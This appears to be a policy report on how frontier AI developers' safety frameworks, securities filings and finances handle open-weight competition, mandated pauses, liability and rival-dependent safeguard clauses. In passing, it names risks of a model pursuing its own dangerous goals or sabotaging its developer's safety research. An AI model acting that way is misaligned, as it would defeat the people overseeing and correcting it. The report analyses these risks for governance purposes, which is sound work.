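# How AI developers' planning documents handle futures that threaten their own business model

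## The documents AI developers plan in, and what their business depends on

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have published plans for how they will act as their models grow stronger. The plans cover which dangerous abilities the companies will test for, what protections they will add, and when they would hold a model back. These companies also owe money to suppliers and answer to investors, and some of the futures that matter most for safety would damage their businesses. Free models might catch up with the ones they sell. A government might order them to stop training, or a court might make them pay for a disaster. To judge how the plans handle such futures, readers need to know what kinds of documents exist, how binding each one is, and what a developer's income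 depends on.

### Policies the developers set for themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on catastrophic risk from its models. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters on users' requests and the model's responses, rewards for people who find ways around those filters, and controls against theft of the model.

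Another threshold concerns models that automate AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if growth in computing power and better algorithms together give a ninefold gain in a normal year, the doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain.

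Anthropic calls this policy voluntary, and enforcement is mostly internal. A designated officer oversees it, staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures. The board can change the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July.

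The largest change came in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. An appendix makes some further commitments depend on what competitors do.

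Two newer documents belong to the framework. One of these, the roadmap, is a published list of safety goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade itself against these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It says it set them because safety work can run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and a public goal makes the work harder to put off. By April 2026 the company had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects.

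Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its current models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the scaling officer approve the report, then pass it to the board and the trust. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. It must get an outside review when a report covers models past the research-automation threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for an outsider to judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for an outside review of any report, though Anthropic may keep the results private. The redactions matter to readers trying to learn what a company has thought about, because a topic missing from the public version may still appear in the full one.

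Executives also write policy essays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, and Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Such essays reach a far wider audience than frameworks do and discuss subjects that frameworks do not cover, such as jobs and geopolitics. No law prescribes their contents. If the company has listed shares, the general ban on deceiving investors applies to what its executives write, but forecasts and opinions are hard to challenge under that ban.

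### Documents the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, which safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

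That provision gives a company a reason to keep the text it files under the law separate from its more ambitious promises. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep them separate, though neither gives this as the reason. Anthropic covers SB 53's definitions and duties in what it calls separate compliance frameworks, saying it wants to keep its main policy focused. OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance document in May and wrote that its older Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "remains the foundation" of its approach.

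OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a compliance document that serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under European rules. It covers cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and it sets tiers of model ability for each category except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI defines severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or losses. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until added protections reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also commits to recording why it accepted a model's risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. In principle, a change in the market or the law could be such a condition.

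In Europe, the binding text is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one recognized way to meet those duties. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety and security framework and to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Anthropic's size, 3% would be about a billion dollars, compared with California's $1 million penalty.

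The securities filing has different readers, who include regulators and investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the SEC's rules (Item 105 of Regulation S-K), the statement must discuss "risk factors", the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. The SEC can demand changes before a sale and sue afterwards. Investors can also sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact it should have included.

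Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and had amended it three times by November 17. The cover of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. Investors therefore rely on the risk of lawsuits to keep the prospectus accurate and complete. That risk gives the lawyers who draft such a filing strong reasons to mention anything that might later go wrong, while people drafting a safety framework face less risk if they leave something out.

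The same cover identifies Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the board. A holding company of the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The people in charge therefore have unusual legal room to accept a loss for the sake of safety, but the company still has to pay its bills.

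Other developers publish less uniform sets:

- Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, first issued in May 2024, whose thresholds it calls critical capability levels. Its parent, Alphabet, files risk factors with the SEC every year.
- Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was still giving away the weights of its main models. It too is a listed company with annual risk factors.
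- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put out a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 and has since become part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026.
- DeepSeek, in China, releases its models' weights along with technical reports, and its September 2025 paper in *Nature* on the R1 model included safety tests.

### How the money comes in and goes out

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic keeps its models' weights on servers it controls or rents and sells access to the models, as OpenAI does with its leading models. Customers subscribe or pay according to how much text the model reads and writes. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its maker cannot recall it after release, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards.

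Anthropic's filing details the finances of the closed business. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought at short notice and therefore at high prices. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes and reflects little of how the underlying business performed.

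Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. About four-fifths of that spending went toward models it had yet to sell.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about thirteen times what it now takes in each year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total in the November 10 amendment at $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, up from $895.4 billion in the amendment eight days earlier. About $70.7 billion comes due within twelve months of the end of September, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in those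 twelve months. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70% by value of the contracts in the original filing, then worth $630 billion, were non-cancellable.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn noted that many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, which would narrow the gap between its commitments and theirs.

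Anthropic also depends on outside capital. Investors put in $65 billion in May 2026, and by the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and it began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Cash, credit and the proceeds of the sale together would cover about a quarter of its commitments. Growth has to supply the rest, and the company's valuation also depends on investors expecting that growth.

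### Three conditions

The accounts above imply that a business of this kind needs a lead over free models, permission to keep building, and an arrangement in which other people bear most of the losses from any great harm. Some developers depend on these conditions more than others. Google and Meta have advertising income and could survive losing any of the three, but a company that relies on selling model access could not survive for long.

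The lead matters because it lets a developer charge more. Any cloud company can host an open-weight model and charge little more than the cost of running it, so buyers will pay extra for a closed model only to the extent that it does something better. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing. At half the price and the same usage, revenue would barely have covered computing, leaving almost nothing for salaries. The real effect would be milder, because lower prices increase usage and some buyers would stay for reliability or support. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Open-weight parity, in which free models match the best closed ones closely enough for most buyers and misusers, would end the closed models' lead.

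Permission to keep building matters because the company must pay for its computing whether or not it is allowed to use it. A pause mandate, meaning a legal order to stop or slow the training or release of models, would prevent Anthropic from using most of its computing as it does now. The company could use the idle machines to serve customers if there were enough demand. The damage would depend on the order's terms. An order that covered only training would leave current sales intact for a time, and if it applied to every developer, it would also preserve the leader's advantage. An order that applied to a single company, or that also stopped sales, would be far worse for any company it covered.

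The last condition concerns external costs, which are losses that fall on people outside a transaction. If someone uses a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought access to it. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which cost the world trillions of dollars. No developer could pay such a sum, and bankruptcy would limit what victims could recover. Anthropic's policy does weigh harm to the world against benefit to the world, but this doesn't make the company pay for the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models carried a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected cost would be $10 billion a year, or $5 billion every six months, about three times Anthropic's adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026. If a liability rule made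 the developer pay that cost, through damages or compulsory insurance, the condition would no longer hold, and with these numbers the developer would lose money.

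## What counts as a blind spot in a plan

An AI developer's safety framework may not mention that the company could lose its lead over free models, lose permission to keep building, or have to pay for large harms. The omission alone doesn't prove a fault, because no document covers everything and the company may have addressed these risks elsewhere. Readers need a test for blind spots that gives the same result whether or not they trust the company.

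### Four conditions

A blind spot is a future that meets all of these conditions:

- It was foreseeable when the developer published the document.
- It bears on something the developer promises there.
- The developer could have addressed it in that document.
- The document contains no trigger for it, no action to take and no person responsible.

Theft of a model's weights is a convenient example because every developer wants to prevent it and none has a commercial reason to avoid the subject. It has been foreseeable since at least early 2023, when someone stole internal messages from OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's April 2025 revision, recalls that incident. A company that promises to filter dangerous requests cannot keep its promise once a thief runs the model elsewhere without the filters. And a company can write about theft without helping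 thieves, as long as it leaves out the details of its defenses. A framework with no trigger, action or responsible person for theft would therefore have a blind spot.

The hardest condition to judge is often whether the developer could have addressed a future. For instance, a company cannot know what a government will decide, but it can write down what it would do after each likely decision. What was foreseeable depends on when the document was written, so a judgment about one version may not hold for the next.

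Not every gap in a plan is a blind spot. A framework on catastrophic risk does not need to cover copyright suits or staff turnover unless the resulting loss would stop the developer from carrying out the safeguards it promises. Similarly, a collapse in prices matters to a safety plan if revenue pays for the plan, even though the collapse would not be a catastrophe for the public.

A company may also cover the subject in another document. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it removed all references to cyber operations without giving a reason, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI. But Anthropic's separate compliance framework sets two tiers of ability for cyber offense, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading developers twice a year.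 Someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy might miss this and report a blind spot about cyberattacks.

Companies also keep some plans private. These plans can still protect the public, but outsiders cannot hold anyone to them. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor strategy using public evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, that a company with strong internal practices might score below one with weaker practices and better paperwork. A blind spot is therefore a finding about a document, and it doesn't show whether the people who wrote it knew of the danger and kept quiet or never looked. If a company has redacted the passage where the subject would appear, the right entry is "unknown".

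### A scale with four steps

Documents differ in how far they go with a given future, and four steps are enough to sort them:

- Absent: the document contains nothing about it.
- Mentioned: the developer acknowledges it but attaches no trigger, action or responsible person.
- Handled by an exception: the developer states which of its own rules will loosen or lapse if the future arrives.
- Planned for: the document has a trigger, an action that deals with the event and someone responsible.

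A future that a document omits or only mentions is a blind spot if it meets the other conditions. An exception gets its own step because the developer foresaw the future and decided to release itself from a duty, which can be defensible. A document that names a trigger and an action but puts nobody in charge contains an incomplete plan, and a fair reader should name the missing part.

On theft of weights, real frameworks fall at most points on the scale. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, contains no security measures and only a faint acknowledgment that it might need them, so it ranks barely above "absent". xAI's August 2025 document reaches "mentioned" because the company writes, without detail, that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* notes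 that the document contains nothing on how xAI's security will improve.

Anthropic's policy belongs on two steps, depending on the thief. The company commits unconditionally to its existing security controls, which it designed to stop attackers less powerful than states. The policy handles theft by states by exception. Stopping a hostile state would take something like Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND. That level is among the commitments Anthropic turned into industry recommendations in February, and Williams and Freund read the new text to mean that Anthropic will go beyond its current protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

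Google DeepMind comes closest to a full plan for preventing theft. Its April 2026 framework matches each capability threshold to a RAND security level: a little above Level 2 for models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and Level 4 for models that could automate it. The framework adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at the company can halt a release independently of its executives.

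The scale records whether a plan exists but little about its quality. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security controls to its "High" threshold, so it has a trigger and an action. But the controls are mostly general principles such as "zero trust" and multi-factor authentication, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can judge a company's security from a list like that.

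All of this concerns preventing a theft, but a company can be ready to prevent a theft without being ready for a future in which one has already happened. Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's plan, giving it high marks for its security thresholds and zero for procedures to follow after an incident. Five of the twelve companies they studied got 10% or less for such procedures. Anthropic had promised to develop some, including pausing training and restricting access, and NVIDIA had promised regular safety drills.

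### Where planning for failure is compulsory

Banks plan for their own collapse because regulators make them. After the 2008 crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority began requiring reverse stress tests, and its successor as bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, kept the rule. In an ordinary stress test, a bank picks a bad scenario, such as a one-third fall in house prices, and calculates its losses. A reverse stress test requires the bank to start from the failure of its business and work back to the events that would cause it, so the bank can't consider only scenarios it would survive.

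The British definition of failure is broader than running out of money. A business plan stops being viable once markets lose so much confidence in the bank that others refuse to trade with it or supply capital, and that can happen while it still has plenty of cash. The test then runs as follows:

1. The bank defines the point at which its business plan would no longer be viable.
2. It looks for events, alone or in combination, that would bring it to that point.
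3. It judges how likely they are.
4. If the chance of failure is higher than the bank is willing to accept, it changes the business or adds protections.
5. Senior managers or the board review the written results, which the supervisor can also demand.

In 2012 guidance for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, American regulators recommended reverse stress tests. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires very large banks to write a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down the rest of the financial system. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation both find a plan not credible, they can demand a new one, then impose tighter capital rules or limits on growth, and eventually order the bank to sell parts of itself. In Britain the Bank of England draws up the resolution plans, using information that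 banks must supply, and the largest banks must also assess their own readiness.

Outsiders know little about what reverse stress tests achieve, or how many failures they have prevented, because banks share the results with supervisors in confidence. More is public about living wills. In April 2016 the two American agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. Wells Fargo's revised plan fell short again that December, and the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it fixed the faults, which it did within months. In June 2024 the agencies still found weaknesses in four big banks' plans, mostly in how the banks would unwind their derivatives.

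So the reviews have force, at least on paper, but evidence from actual failures is less encouraging. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but chose to arrange a takeover by UBS instead. Organizations in other fields have also run scenario exercises that helped them little when the event came.

### A reverse stress test for an imaginary developer

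Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice requires AI developers to run such a test, but it is easy to sketch one with invented numbers. Suppose a developer takes in $40 billion a year. It owes $24 billion a year on computing contracts it cannot cancel and spends $10 billion on everything else, including $2 billion on security, monitoring and safety research. It has $30 billion in cash, and its lenders can demand early repayment if its cash falls below $6 billion.

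The developer defines failure as reaching that $6 billion floor within two years. It now adds $6 billion a year to its cash. To fail, it would have to lose $24 billion over the two years, or $12 billion a year, so revenue would have to fall 45%, to $22 billion. The next step is to ask what could cause such a fall or do equivalent damage.

| Event | Size that would cause failure within two years (invented numbers) |
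|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up | Prices fall by 60% and usage grows by only 37.5% |
| A government order stops all sales | The order lasts about eight and a half months |
| A court awards damages | The developer pays $36 billion beyond its insurance |
| Two smaller shocks coincide | Revenue falls by 20% and the developer pays $20 billion in damages |

The last row shows why the exercise is worth running, since either shock alone would leave the developer with more than $20 billion. Suppose its staff put the chance of both shocks at 4% over two years and the board will accept only 1%. The company could negotiate a right to cancel a third of its computing contracts after two consecutive quarters of falling revenue, and put the finance chief in charge of using it. If it canceled at the start of the slump, it would have $22 billion left after both shocks.

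A safety plan might fail well before the company does, because managers short of cash could cut the $2 billion safety budget long before any lender demanded repayment. A second test should therefore start from the day the developer stops paying for its safeguards. One remedy would be to put two years of that budget, $4 billion, in an account that creditors can't reach. A living will would set out what happens if the developer goes bankrupt. The weights of its best model would be among its most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. Somebody would need the authority and the money to keep the weights secure in the meantime.

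### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Several outside bodies compare or grade safety frameworks. In the most detailed published scoring, the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues judged twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion gets a mark from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and vague wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a firm commitment. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

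The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, and the study discloses this. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its separate online ratings in July.

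The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers much more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence the institute gathered up to June 3, and could weight the indicators within each area as they saw fit. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, and the French company Mistral had the lowest, 0.33.

| Company | SaferAI study, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Future of Life Institute, overall |
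|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The two gradings put these companies in almost the same order, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute took the structure of its framework section and some of the evidence from SaferAI, and its own panel decided only the grades. The companies had also changed several of the documents between the two assessments.

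METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what twelve companies' policies have in common on testing, security, safeguards and accountability, but does not score them. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues mention two other ways academics have proposed to assess these policies, a 2024 rubric with seven criteria graded from A to F and a list of nine criteria, but the papers that proposed them did not apply them to any company.

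Neither SaferAI's criteria nor the institute's indicators test whether a developer has planned for a future that would hurt it. A few come close, such as SaferAI's criterion on whether a company has a policy to pause development when its safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top mark of 50% on it, although their commitments had quite different flaws. OpenAI had not addressed how it would withdraw a model already in use, while Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled an attack. An incomplete plan and a plan with an exception can thus get the same score, which is one reason to use the four steps as well. The criterion also covers only halts that the developer chooses, not those a government orders.

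SaferAI also asks whether companies watch for changes in risk outside their own models, which would include the spread of capable open-weight models. Google DeepMind scored 50%, Meta scored 25%, and the other ten companies scored 10% or less. The criterion is about danger to the public, so a company could get full marks without considering how open-weight models would affect its income.

The Future of Life Institute expects companies to specify "clear criteria for when they would halt" development or deployment. It also records whether they have endorsed the October 2025 statement it organized, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Endorsing the statement would commit a developer to something costly, but it would hardly be a plan. Another indicator covers how companies respond to serious incidents, including deaths that families blame on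 chatbots. It concerns harm that has already occurred, not how a company would pay for a much larger disaster.

SaferAI's criteria draw on banking and include board risk committees, risk officers and internal audits, but they omit the reverse stress test. Under the written criteria, a developer could earn top marks from either body without explaining how it would cope with open-weight models that match its own, a mandated pause or a ruinous court judgment.

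## Clauses that loosen safeguards when rivals do not match them

When a developer's safety framework addresses a threat to its market position, it usually does so through a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safeguards or delays depend on what its rivals do. Some clauses release the developer from a promise if a rival behaves carelessly. Others commit it to a stricter standard only once rivals have adopted it. Both kinds count as handling a future by exception on the four-step scale.

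### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain that the company paired each capability level with a set of protections and committed to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that promise twenty months later.

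Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it added a footnote with a much less demanding condition. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. So for its last sixteen months, the promise in the policy's opening sentence depended on what rivals did.

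Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, made this condition central. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue that it had addressed the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals. The timing is consistent with Anthropic wanting to escape the rule before it applied, but also with Anthropic having found the rule unworkable. The company complained at the time that the assessments were more subjective than it liked.

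Anthropic has changed the research threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with a test of whether the overall pace of progress was double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added that the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It also requires that a continuing trend seem likely to bring more acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

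Anthropic said it made the July change so that the threshold would capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and exclude steady progress sustained by AI. The distinction is sensible, but the company's strongest commitments about competitors apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those past this threshold. Making the threshold harder to meet therefore also delays those commitments.

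### What is now conditional

At the research threshold, whatever its rivals do, Anthropic plans to finish ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for problems, and systematically assess its models' behavior. It also plans to become better at finding weaknesses in its own filters than all the outside participants in its established bounty programs combined.

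Under the recommendation for the industry, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its model would not make anyone, even with the backing of a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the chance that the model itself has dangerous goals. Anthropic's plan mostly lists activities rather than a result to achieve, so the company could complete all of them and still be unable to argue that its model was safe.

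Appendix A ties the company to the recommendations in some circumstances. It describes three scenarios:

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it then commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
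| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

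In the lead scenario, Anthropic's duty to delay ends when a rival catches up, even if Anthropic still has no convincing safety argument. The scenario about competitors' safety requires good evidence on every relevant company, so one careless or secretive rival is enough to remove the duty. The appendix requires no delay when Anthropic has a close rival and can't tell how safe that rival is, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

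### The marginal-risk argument

A company that goes ahead in that situation will probably make a marginal-risk argument, claiming that its model adds little danger because others already pose similar danger. Anthropic allows itself to make this argument under certain conditions. If it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to others, it must use its risk report to compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

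If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report instead of just receiving it. This gives the trustees a veto when commercial pressure is greatest. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major.

Marginal-risk arguments can be correct and still lead to a bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies sell equally capable models and 100 people a year try to use one for an attack. If all five companies block such requests, two attackers succeed. Then one company drops its safeguards, most attackers switch to its model, and 80 succeed. If any one of the other four then drops its safeguards, only five more attackers succeed. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but if all four drop their safeguards, all 100 attackers succeed. If the first company later restores its safeguards,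 hardly anything improves, because attackers can use the other four models.

### OpenAI's clause and its counterparts

OpenAI added its own competitor clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk. It sets itself four conditions:

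1. It must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened and changed the risk.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can prove that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic takes on its strictest duties only if it can prove that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. When the evidence is poor, as it usually is between secretive companies, OpenAI's default is caution and Anthropic's is to continue. OpenAI must also confirm a release, so it cannot loosen its safeguards just because it expects a rival to be careless, which Anthropic's old footnote would have allowed. The comparison with the rival's safeguards is a weak test, because a company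 can be more protective than a rival that has almost none and still protect very little. The clause therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgment of overall risk.

The clause was still part of OpenAI's framework in September 2026, but it may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model was unusually good at cyberattack. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for the company, and still linked to the April 2025 revision as the framework in force. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said a framework for safety documentation during training was still in progress.

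Google DeepMind used vaguer language in the February 2025 edition of its framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It has since revised the framework, most recently in April 2026, so this wording reflects the company's thinking in early 2025 and may not bind it now.

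Meta's February 2025 framework does not need a separate exception, because its rule for stopping applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, the rule does not apply to Meta's. xAI's August 2025 document instead sets fixed scores, such as requiring a model to answer fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous requests it is supposed to refuse. These scores do not change when a rival becomes careless, though xAI can change them.

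The EU's Code of Practice also lets companies compare models, but it does so to let a signatory do less testing if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference can be another company's model only if the signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. There must also be good grounds to think its risks are acceptable, so a rival's dangerous model can't serve as the standard.

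### The collective-action argument

Anthropic used the idea of a collective-action problem to justify the February rewrite. In such a problem, each party would be better off if all of them showed restraint, but none wants to be the only one. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, that a company pausing alone would let careless developers set the pace, and that one that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

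The claim about total risk is clearly right for misuse, since a terrorist blocked by one company's filters can try another's model. It fits other dangers less well. If a model sabotages its own developer's research, or a spy steals its weights, rivals' carelessness doesn't reduce the harm. Anthropic can answer that the public cares about the sum of these risks, which no company can keep low by itself. That is true, but it shows only that one company's safeguards aren't enough, and a company can accept that and still keep every safeguard it has.

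The effect of a lone pause matters much more. Anthropic wrote in February, and repeated in July, that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Whether a pause hands the lead to a careless developer depends on who is in second place. If that company has similar safeguards, the public loses little. The length of the pause also matters, because a developer with a three-month lead can use that time for safety work and still be level with its rivals at the end. A leader that keeps going may also speed up everyone else. Anthropic's chief executive concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

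Amodei replies that several groups can build powerful AI, including some in authoritarian states that must not build it first. This is a strong objection to stopping for years, but a weaker one to stopping for weeks. There is some evidence that developers can survive short pauses. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, but evidently judged the disadvantage bearable.

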